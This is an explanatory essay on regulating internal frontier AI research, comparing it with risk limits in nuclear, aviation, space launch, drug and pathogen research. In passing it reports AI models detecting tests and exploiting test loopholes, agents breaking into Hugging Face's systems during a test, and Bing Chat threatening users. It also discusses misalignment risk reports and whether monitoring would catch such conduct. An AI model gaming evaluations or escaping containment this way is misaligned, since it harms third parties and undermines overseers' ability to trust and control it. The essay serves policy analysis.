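# Should AI research be allowed risks that regulators refuse elsewhere? The debate over a "grey zone" of AI development

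## What the dispute is about

Most government rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) apply when a company offers a system to outsiders. Before that point, the developer largely decides what to build, how to test it and when to stop. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found this emphasis in the rules that the United States and the European Union enacted or proposed in 2025, though some of those rules also cover systems that never leave the company. They contrast this with American nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, and with drug companies, which must send regulators their trial plans and results before and during testing. The dispute is about whether AI research that could itself do harm should keep its greater freedom, and so be allowed to run risks that regulators refuse elsewhere.

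In a hypothetical case, a company trains a large AI model to find the limits of a new training method. Its researchers use the model to write code and run experiments, but the company never intends to sell it and no customer ever uses it. If a law's duties begin when a model is sold, they never apply to this one, whatever it can do.

AI companies keep some models unreleased. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions an unreleased, experimental model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025. Another OpenAI model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as "internal-only", was the main driver of a break-in at another company's systems in July 2026.

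### From training to release

The model in the invented case is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and answering scientific questions, while a narrow system does only one.

Developers first collect an immense number of examples, largely from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as it goes. The weights store the result of all that computation, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. They are therefore worth stealing as soon as training ends, even if the company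 has no plans to release the model.

Pre-training produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but little polish, which developers then refine in post-training. One of the main post-training techniques is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards some outputs and penalises others to make the rewarded kinds more likely. The reward can come from people's preferences between two answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a piece of code works.

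Developers test models throughout development, so there is no clear point at which building ends and testing begins. Bengio and colleagues describe a loop in which developers apply some post-training, run tests (called evaluations), and repeat until the results meet their specifications. Test results are also becoming harder to trust, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test.

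Some tests are risky in their own right. To find out whether the model could break into computers, the company has to let it try, perhaps with its usual safeguards switched off. Engineers normally do this in an isolated test environment, a computer set-up meant to keep the model away from other systems. They often call this a "sandbox", but lawyers use the same word for a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which a firm may test something under relaxed or clarified rules for a limited time. The Regulatory Review's *Creating a Safe Testing Space for High-Risk AI* (2023) discusses the legal kind, in which a high-risk system is tested under the authorities' supervision. A company can have either without the other, so it is clearer to call the engineers' version an "isolated test environment" and keep "sandbox" for the legal scheme.

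Extra software can turn the model into an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little or no human oversight. If a model only answers questions, most of the harm it can do depends on a person acting on the answer. But an agent can create files, take actions on the web and hand tasks to other agents, so a mistake in an experiment can have effects before anyone has read the agent's output.

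If the model does well, the researchers may start to rely on it. This is internal deployment, the use of an AI system for real work inside the company that built it. Kwon and Casper distinguish it from development, when the tool is not yet operational, and from external deployment, when customers or the public get access. Internal systems often run with fewer safeguards than the public versions, and some are "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Internal systems may also have permissions that no customer would get, such as access to the company's private code or the ability to start new training runs. The practice is already widespread. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code.

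It can be hard to say when internal deployment starts. In January, one researcher in the invented company asks the model to check a script. By March, a whole team uses it to write experimental code, and by June, work on the next model would stall without it. Nobody decided on a particular day to deploy it. Kwon and Casper make the general point that a model may pass from experiment to everyday reliance without any single event that clearly counts as "deployment". It is then unclear when a rule requiring an assessment before deployment should apply.

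This company never releases a model, which would mean giving outsiders access to it. There are two main ways to do this. The developer can keep the weights on its own machines and let customers send requests through an interface, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Developers of commercial systems usually also build the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. After launch, developers monitor how people use the product and update it.

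A model can shape what outsiders receive even if its developer never releases it. It might write code for the company's commercial products, or act as the "teacher" in distillation, in which developers train a second, usually smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment because a company's use of its private models helps determine which public models exist later, and how soon.

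### What "grey zone" means

The grey zone is AI research and development whose risks are uncertain and which no regulator has clearly permitted or forbidden. The term has no agreed legal meaning, and no statute defines the zone's limits. Writers use similar terms loosely. For example, *AI regulation* (Malakian, 2026), a column in the trade publication WatersTechnology, is about who should eliminate the "gray areas" in AI rules.

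Research belongs in the grey zone only if it is both risky and not clearly covered by law. Plenty of unregulated research is harmless, such as training a tiny model to sort photographs of leaves, and there is little reason to argue about it. Other acts are risky, but their legal status is clear. Breaking into a stranger's computers, for example, is a crime in most countries, even when the motive is scientific. The invented company's model falls between these cases. Its abilities are new, nobody can say with confidence what it would do with more tools and less supervision, and the law may not address whether the company can go ahead.

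Because the risk is uncertain, policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their dangers accumulates slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, serious harm may occur first.

The legal uncertainty arises instead because "research" covers several activities. Fundamental research investigates how AI systems behave or what they could do, with no particular product in view. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more. The invented company is arguably doing both, since it wants to understand a training method and will have a stronger model if the method works. Once the model helps write its successor's code, the company is also using it for ordinary business. How the work is classified can determine which duties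 apply, because some laws exempt research. The EU's AI Act, for example, excludes systems made and used solely for scientific research and development.

### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about the grey zone often mix up three questions: how much risk is acceptable, who may decide, and at what stage rules should begin. Answering one settles very little about the others.

How much risk is acceptable is partly a question about values, though it is easily mistaken for one about facts. People also disagree widely about the size of the danger. Daniel Castro recounts in *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, warning that the people building advanced AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic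 (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend), agreed with the warning and personally estimated the danger at above 10 percent. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) puts the odds of an AI catastrophe "on the low side".

People who agreed on the probability of harm could still disagree about whether to allow an experiment. Suppose everyone accepted that an experiment had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing serious damage. Some would allow it because it would probably lead to a medical advance, and others would refuse because the people who might suffer had never agreed to take part. Their answers would also depend on whether "serious damage" meant losing the company's own servers or harming millions of strangers.

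Even if everyone agreed on the acceptable level of risk, they would still have to settle who judges whether a given experiment falls below it. In much of AI research, the developer does. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which set out what a developer will do if its models reach certain levels of ability. Bengio and colleagues note that most such risk management is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law. The alternatives include a government agency, an outside evaluator, or a legislature that fixes the limits in advance.

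Regulators need information that the developer holds. They can learn about a product on the market from sources such as user complaints and outside research, but they have no such sources for a model kept inside a company. According to Kwon and Casper, regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist or what they can do. Giving an agency the decision would therefore achieve little unless it also had a way to learn that a decision was needed.

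Rules could begin at several points along the path that the invented model took: before training, during it, before internal use, before release, or only after someone has been harmed. Ordinary product law tends to favour a check before sale. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the examples of crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. The main risk from these products falls on the consumer, so a test before sale comes early enough. METR argues that this approach is inadequate for AI because a model can be dangerous while it is still inside the company. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that favours rules before deployment, adds that agents may disrupt the usual order of training a system first and then deploying it.

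The three questions are easy to confuse. A very cautious person might say "leave research alone", which can sound like a willingness to accept large risks, because they believe that nearly all of the danger arises in use. Someone else might want rules from the first day of training but be content for companies to apply them to themselves. A third person might tolerate a good deal of risk as long as an elected government had approved it.

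### The main positions

One camp would regulate the uses of AI and leave research free. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, argued for this before a British parliamentary group in January 2026. CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026) quotes his advice: "Do not regulate research and development." He did want regulation of AI deployments that may have a big impact on people's rights. This position chiefly concerns the stage at which rules should begin.

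A middle position would regulate research once it becomes dangerous enough. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. Lorica describes a more specific proposal of this type that would require companies to evaluate their internal models before using them to develop the next ones. Lorica finds it more practical than a ban, at least in principle, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model had met them.

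The most restrictive position is that some research should stop until someone has shown it to be safe. This usually means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces further improvements. Some proposals would pause that work, and others would prohibit the development of "superintelligence", roughly an AI far more capable than people. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, doubts that a ban would mean much without a clear definition, and asks whether it would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline. The invented company's model was doing that kind of work by June.

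## How much risk other fields allow in research

The debate assumes that regulators of aircraft, medicines or reactors would refuse risks that AI researchers are free to take. That assumption is roughly half right. Several regulators put a number on the risk the public may bear, and the numbers are small. But many of the same agencies have looser rules for research than for products, and let people take drugs and fly aircraft that nobody could lawfully sell. In return, they ask for some mix of consent, distance from the public and containment, and usually for evidence before the work starts.

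### Limits with numbers attached

Britain has the most general system for limiting risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, explains it in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). American agencies set their limits one industry at a time.

| Activity | Limit or goal | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Work in Britain | 1 in 1,000 a year | One worker's chance of death |
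| British industry, risk to the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | One person's chance of death |
| Major accident at a British industrial site | 1 in 5,000 a year | Chance of a single accident that kills 50 or more |
| US nuclear power plants | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents | A nearby resident's chance of prompt death from a reactor accident |
| Airliners | About 1 in a billion per flight hour | Chance of each system failure that would be catastrophic |
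| US commercial space launches | 0.0001 per launch | Expected deaths and serious injuries among the whole public |
| US commercial space launches | 1 in a million per launch | Any one person's chance of death or serious injury |

HSE treats risks above its limits as intolerable in all but exceptional cases, and calls a yearly chance of death below one in a million "broadly acceptable". Between the two, a company must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, the operator of a chemical site had to answer two questions: what more can I do to reduce the risks, and why have I not done it? The operator could give cost as a reason only if it was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

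Suppose a new valve would remove a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of one death at a plant with 20 years left to run. The valve would prevent 0.02 expected deaths. HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the benefit is worth £33,000. For risks close to the intolerable limit, the guidance mentions ten times the benefit as a suggested maximum for spending, so an operator already just under the limit might still have to install the valve unless it cost more than £330,000.

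The legal duties behind this system cover laboratories as well as factories, but HSE did not intend one set of numbers for everything. It first worked out the approach for nuclear power, in a 1988 document. The 1992 revision explains that some hazards are arguably more acceptable than others. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* states that the categories of unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable apply to risks "whether or not they are quantifiable".

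Regulators based the airliner figure on the accident rate at the time. Serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. That suggested a ceiling of one such accident per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that about 100 different system failures could destroy an airliner, and divided the ceiling equally among them.

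Flight testing can't confirm that an aircraft meets this limit, because a billion flight hours is about 114,000 years in the air. Engineers instead make their case with component data, backup systems and evidence of how they built the software. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites DO-178C, an aviation standard that requires documentation and traceability throughout the software's life cycle. A limit on the finished product therefore also governs much of its development.

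In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a goal that the risk of dying in a reactor accident should be no more than a tenth of one percent of the risk of dying in other accidents. An American's yearly chance of dying in an accident was then about five in 10,000, so the goal works out to about one in two million a year. A similar goal covers cancer deaths. The NRC uses these goals to judge its rules as a whole, not to license individual plants.

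For space launches, the main limit is on expected casualties. Analysts multiply the probability of each possible failure by the number of people it would kill or seriously injure, then add up the results. The older launch rule, which LegalFix reproduces, limits the total to 0.0001. In 2016 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, began to require a single total for falling debris, toxic release and blast. Under the current rule, eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, an operator may launch only if all risks to the public meet the criteria. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) had already limited the risk to any one person to one in a million per launch for each hazard.

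FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) covers the separate requirements that launch operators must also satisfy for accidents with severe consequences. Ways to satisfy them include having a means of ending the flight safely and showing that a foreseeable failure would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties. The casualty calculation assumes the failure has occurred, so an operator can't lower the figure by arguing that the failure is very unlikely. This seems a useful precedent for anyone who distrusts small probabilities.

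### Easier terms for research

American law explicitly favours research in its rules for small reactors. The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to impose only the minimum regulation on research reactors that will protect the public and still permit "widespread and diverse research". Operators still need a licence. Research reactors are also far smaller than those in power plants, so an accident could do much less damage.

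The FAA makes a similar allowance for rockets. A company testing a reusable suborbital design can apply for an experimental permit, which does not require the expected-casualty calculation. The company must instead analyse the hazards and keep the rocket inside an area with no densely populated places. It may not carry passengers or cargo for pay.

**Experimental aircraft** get comparable treatment. The maker of an airliner has to prove the design is safe before it can carry paying passengers, but an experimenter can get a certificate by telling the FAA what the aircraft is, what the flights are for and where they will take place, plus anything else the agency thinks it needs to protect the public. The pilot accepts the danger knowingly and must warn anyone else on board that the aircraft is experimental. People on the ground haven't agreed to the risk, so the aircraft must ordinarily avoid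 densely populated areas. It must also stay in an assigned test area, where a crash would hurt few people, until its operator has shown that it is controllable.

**First human drug trials** rely much more on consent. In the United States, the company begins with laboratory and animal studies, then sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with a manufacturing record and a trial plan. It must then wait 30 days, during which the FDA can block the trial. An ethics committee separate from the researchers must also approve the trial. Each volunteer must then give informed consent after hearing about the known risks. These Phase I trials usually involve a few dozen people, and doctors typically start with a low dose and raise it as results come in.

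At this point the company does not have to show that the drug works. According to Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Phase I tests for basic toxicity, usually in people without the disease, and Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients. The regulator decides whether the drug can be sold only after all three phases are complete. It has a veto over the process, and the company must keep producing data to move forward.

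The first dose of a new drug can still be dangerous when volunteers consent and trials proceed in stages. In March 2006, researchers in London gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men, at one five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in monkeys. All six suffered multiple organ failure, and all survived. The researchers had dosed them within minutes of one another, so the first man's reaction came too late to protect the others. European regulators later advised staggering the doses in high-risk trials, but continued to allow first human trials.

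Research on **dangerous pathogens** can endanger people far from the laboratory. An American laboratory that wants to hold a listed agent, such as Ebola virus or the anthrax bacterium, must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture. The FBI screens the people who will have access. The laboratory must show inspectors its plans for safety, security and emergencies, and report any theft, loss or release. Certain experiments need specific approval first. These rules apply to possession, so a private laboratory must comply even if it has no product and no government money.

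A joint manual from the CDC and the National Institutes of Health defines four **biosafety levels**, which describe how microbes are contained. Level 1 is for well-understood organisms that do not usually make healthy adults ill. Level 2 covers moderate hazards. Level 3 covers microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, and calls for controlled access and inward airflow. Level 4 is for the most lethal agents without good treatments, which staff handle in sealed cabinets or while wearing pressurised suits with their own air supply. The manual is advisory, but funders and the pathogen rules make much of it binding in practice. Neighbours depend on the building and the people who run it for protection from a danger that laboratory staff know about and accept.

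American policy has been least settled on **gain-of-function research**, which here means experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous. In 2011, the public learned that two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House halted new federal funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily.

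Funding resumed in December 2017, with a government panel reviewing the most worrying proposals. Researchers had to persuade the panel that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would answer the question equally well. A broader policy, issued in May 2024, was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the White House replaced the 2024 policy. The order's 120-day deadline for doing so passed in September 2025 without a replacement.

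Pathogen research is the closest parallel to frontier AI research, because a failure could harm people who had no part in the work and no chance to refuse the risk. In July 2026, an OpenAI test reached another company's systems. Pathogen research is also the field where American regulators have relied least on numbers. None of the pathogen rules described here sets a numerical limit on the chance of a pandemic. Officials have relied on containment and case-by-case permission, and halted funding when they lost confidence in both. The gain-of-function policies work mainly through grants, so they have had little control over privately funded work, and companies fund most frontier AI research.

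AI developers can isolate a test and limit access to a model, which may provide some of the same protections. The larger difference is in what researchers must prove, and to whom. Carpenter and Ezell point out that every drug under study in the United States must have an official investigational status, so the regulator knows about the research. The hypothetical company that trains a model for its own researchers may not have to prove anything to anyone outside it.

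### Counting expected deaths

The launch limit can be used to compare unlike risks. Suppose an AI experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. Multiplying the two gives one expected death, which is 10,000 times the 0.0001 expected casualties that the FAA allows per launch. To meet the launch limit, the researchers would have to reduce the probability to one in ten billion.

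The same experiment could pass a limit on individual risk. If everyone on Earth is equally exposed, one expected death gives each person a one-in-eight-billion chance of dying, far below the risk that HSE calls broadly acceptable. A limit on individual risk works well for a chemical plant, where the same few people live nearby, but it can allow a small chance of an enormous disaster.

HSE's limit for major accidents comes closer to what is needed. The guidance for chemical sites treats it as one point on a line, with the permitted frequency falling in proportion to the number of deaths. Starting from a limit of one in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths, the line reaches one in 100 million a year for a million deaths. HSE did not propose extending it that far. Still, if the company ran its experiment once a year, it would exceed the British line by a factor of 100 and the American launch limit by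 a factor of 10,000. Most people would call either result unacceptable, but they differ by a factor of 100 depending on which limit is used.

It also matters whether a limit applies to each activity or to the total. The launch rule limits the risk of each launch but not the number of launches, so two hundred launches exactly at the limit would add up to 0.02 expected casualties. An AI company may run thousands of experiments in a year, so a limit per experiment could permit a great deal of risk in total. It would also give the company a reason to divide one large experiment into many small ones.

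All of this assumes that a one-in-a-million risk can be estimated. Launch analysts have records of past rocket failures, models of falling debris and maps of where people live. There may be no comparable record for a new kind of AI experiment. Carpenter and Ezell describe the uncertainty about AI harms as "Knightian", after the economist Frank Knight, meaning that nobody has a sound basis for assigning probabilities. Drug regulators, by contrast, mostly know what to look for, such as liver damage, a common problem that researchers have well-tested ways to measure.

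Such estimates can differ widely, as they did in the debate over gain-of-function research. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each laboratory-year of work on newly created pandemic flu strains carried a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of starting a pandemic, with an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, replied in 2015 that his laboratory's work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of at least three million, even though the field had decades of records on laboratory infections. A regulator with a numerical limit would have had to decide which estimate to believe before applying it.

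A very small risk estimate can also be less reassuring than it looks, because the reasoning behind it may be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this argument in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), with particle colliders as their main example. Suppose researchers calculate a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, but there is a 1% chance that their calculation contains a serious mistake, in which case the true chance is one in 1,000. The overall chance is then about eleven in a million. Nearly all of that comes from the possible mistake, so refining the original calculation would barely change the total.

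In some fields, analysts deal with uncertainty in risk estimates by leaning towards caution. The Open University tells its students that a one-in-a-million estimate is an upper bound, and that the actual risk is probably much lower and could be zero. A guess about AI risk may be too high or too low, and the person who makes it often cannot tell which, so it should not be read as an upper bound.

A numerical risk limit also gives a company's staff a reason not to look for evidence that the company exceeds it. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, even though procedures were formally correct.

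The sum also leaves out consent and who gets the benefits. One expected death among informed volunteers in a cancer trial counts the same as one among strangers who will gain nothing from the experiment. Nor does it count harms other than death or injury, such as the loss of a power grid or of control over important institutions. It is therefore a poor way to decide whether to run an experiment, but a fairly good way to notice that a risk may be significant even when its probability sounds negligible.

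### How AI developers describe risk

AI developers mostly describe risk in words rather than numbers. The main claims about misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend) in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) are that expected harm from the known kind is "low" and that an unknown, severe and pervasive kind is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases "very unlikely" on four supporting claims. In two of them, which draw on experience with earlier models and on the company's own alignment tests, it calls the problem "unlikely". In the other two, which concern training processes, it calls the problem "somewhat unlikely".

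Several moderately reassuring pieces of evidence can together support a strong conclusion, but only if they could not all fail for the same reason. A model that recognises when it is being tested might undermine more than one of them. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Changes in ratings are also hard to interpret. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's rating for misalignment rose from "very low" in its previous report to "low". A reader cannot tell from the labels alone whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

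In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that part of the case. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason will not last, since the company is working to make its models more capable.

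The reviewers criticised the argument more harshly than the conclusion. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. By contrast, a company seeking FDA approval has to supply its trial data and cannot stop the agency from refusing approval.

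METR's other reviews that year followed a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research and development. By November, METR had much better access, including to non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A reviewer can therefore agree with a developer that its risk is low and still doubt that the developer would notice when that changed.

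In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that developers first set a numerical limit on risk, for instance on how far a model may raise the likelihood of a given amount of damage. Developers would use that limit to set capability thresholds, the measured abilities that trigger safeguards, and base most decisions on those thresholds. The three researchers preferred risk limits in principle but thought risk estimates were too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions. They also thought regulators had a better claim than companies to set the limits.

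In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate the probability that a highly advanced system would escape human control, as physicists had calculated the chance that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. In December Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in comments accompanying the Future of Life Institute's ratings of AI companies that he wanted proof that the yearly risk of losing control was no more than one in 100 million. He compared this limit to the requirements for nuclear reactors.

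Lawmakers have been more willing to put a number on the harm than on its probability. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk partly as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It sets no numerical threshold for probability and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, leaves the companies that sign it to define their own tiers of acceptable risk.

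Russell's figure happens to match the value the British line reaches at a million deaths, so it is lenient if losing control of AI would kill everyone. The difficulty is proving that a system meets it. Aviation engineers can defend a figure of one in a billion because they understand how their components fail, but METR's reviewers doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect even a rise in risk. A regulator that adopted Russell's limit now and insisted on proof would in effect stop frontier development until someone invented a way to provide it.

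## The case for leaving AI research free

People who want AI research left free think that even rules much milder than Russell's would do more harm than good. They make six main arguments, which support different amounts of freedom. An argument may justify letting researchers run an experiment without a license, for instance, but not without reporting it.

### Harm comes from use

LeCun, who now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, gave British parliamentarians practical reasons for regulating only the applications of AI. He thought rules on research would slow innovation, prevent collaboration and damage open-source work, according to the parliamentary group's record of the session, APPG AI's *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026). CMS's *Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's note of the same session, adds that he would welcome a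 British AI bill that sped up infrastructure but thought a bill to regulate the technology itself would be "hurtful".

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, spelled out the reasoning behind this position. The argument of Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A model is a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers, so it cannot hurt anyone until somebody puts it to use.
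2. A general-purpose model resembles a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee that every possible use of it will be harmless.
3. The law can instead deal with particular harmful uses and the people responsible for them.

Howard concludes that the law should regulate use, and that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". His rules for use would still be fairly demanding. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks first. If benchtop DNA printers could help someone make a pathogen, he would secure the printers, which is a big job but a smaller one than restricting the world's computers.

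But developers use models long before releasing them, often to test them. OpenAI was running a test in July 2026 when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. LeCun himself had warned in January that current agents cannot predict the consequences of their actions. CFA Institute quotes him as calling this "a very bad way of designing systems".

In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun answers that the break-in was "totally preventable". He said the agents did exactly what people asked of them in isolated test environments that were leaky and horribly designed, and that many AI labs do not understand cybersecurity.

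Howard may well be right about the cause, but with this answer he gives up the claim that research is harmless until deployment. If poor containment let the agents out, the obvious remedy is a containment standard that applies inside the laboratory. His argument can still hold if "use" includes any test in which a model could act on real systems. His disclosure rule would then cover some experiments, and his position would be much closer to that of people who want rules for dangerous internal models.

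LeCun also thinks there is plenty of time. In January he compared worrying about superintelligence now to worrying about turbojets in 1915. Park Ji-eun (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun: "AI Domination of Humanity Is Science Fiction"* that LeCun said in Seoul that October that AI advances gradually and mostly reproduces existing knowledge, except in mathematics and software. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. The exception for software is large, since an agent needs software skills to break into a computer or help build its successor. The comparison with jets also supports his opponents, because aviation standards govern how engineers write an aircraft's software years before it carries passengers.

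### Learning by trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the classic version of the second argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people discover most hazards, and most ways of reducing them, by trying things and correcting their mistakes. A rule that allows only trials already shown to be safe therefore blocks the trials that could have supplied the proof. He concluded that societies should usually allow trials and improve their ability to recover from errors.

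Andrea O'Sullivan and Adam Thierer applied similar reasoning to AI in *Counterpoint* (2018). They defend "permissionless innovation", in which governments let new technology go ahead by default and mostly deal with harm afterwards. They argue that excessive caution also has victims, who go unseen. They blame slow American approval of misoprostol, a drug for gastric ulcers, for up to 15,000 deaths in the 1980s. They also cite a model in which a 5% regulatory delay to driverless cars leads to 15,500 additional deaths and a 25% delay leads to 112,400.

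But these figures concern the approval of products. American drug regulators let companies test medicines on people well before allowing their sale. A reader could accept every figure in *Counterpoint* and still want safety rules for experiments. If anything, the figures are evidence against strict regulation of uses, which are what LeCun and Howard would regulate.

Trial and error also works only if people survive the errors, notice them and pass on what they learned. Some AI errors might be permanent, and if so, it is valuable to keep the option of avoiding them. Even recoverable errors can be hard to predict. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

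The shuttle fleet's 24 successful flights before the accident were weak evidence of safety. If each flight had a 12% chance of disaster, 24 in a row would still succeed about 5% of the time, so the record could not confidently rule out a risk that high. An AI company that has run a few dozen experiments without incident has similarly weak evidence that its experiments are safe.

Companies can also keep what they learn to themselves. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but, as Casper and colleagues complain, never published a report on what had gone wrong. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that an unpublished advance is not research at all, because people easily fool themselves when no outsider can check their work. He allows that safety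 might justify keeping more research private, but warns that secrecy slows everyone down, including those who practice it. By his standard, much of what AI companies do with their unreleased models would not count as research.

A defender of trial and error can fairly reply that nobody learns from an experiment that never took place. Regulators could meet both concerns by allowing the trial and requiring the company to share what it finds, especially when something goes wrong. That would preserve most of Wildavsky's argument, but it would impose a duty on research.

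### The demand for evidence first

A related view is that governments should wait for evidence of danger before they regulate. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimates of the risk from human-level AI mean little, because there are no past data to calibrate them. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, took a milder position and called for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies in particular.

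There are good reasons to wait before regulating AI research. The drawbacks of a rule are fairly certain, while its benefits may depend on a danger that never appears, and a badly aimed rule can be hard to repeal. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, proposes a cycle in which research identifies risks, regulators act on the findings, and the government then funds work on the remaining questions. Car safety now works this way. Investigators collect accident reports, engineers design crash tests around them, and regulators update the standards.

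For decades, however, people learned about the dangers of cars largely through bad luck. Frazier wants AI risk research to come earlier, and to come before regulation. He does not expect companies to pay for it if they are left alone, because it rarely makes money. He calls instead for public funding and an international body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which periodically assesses the state of climate science.

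Casper and colleagues make the strongest reply to the demand for evidence. They argue that the existing evidence is skewed, partly because the companies facing regulation produce or fund so much of it. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily spot a model's openly hostile remarks about a group, for example, but have more trouble detecting subtle associations that persist after developers have trained the model not to make such remarks. A policy based only on the available evidence will tend to neglect harms that are hard to study.

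They compare some of the rhetoric to that of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research to delay rules. They also report that five of the 17 people behind *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* had industry ties that the article did not disclose. The criticism of the disclosure is reasonable, but it does not show that the argument is wrong. The article called for a registry of models and for incident reporting, but did not say what regulators should do about either.

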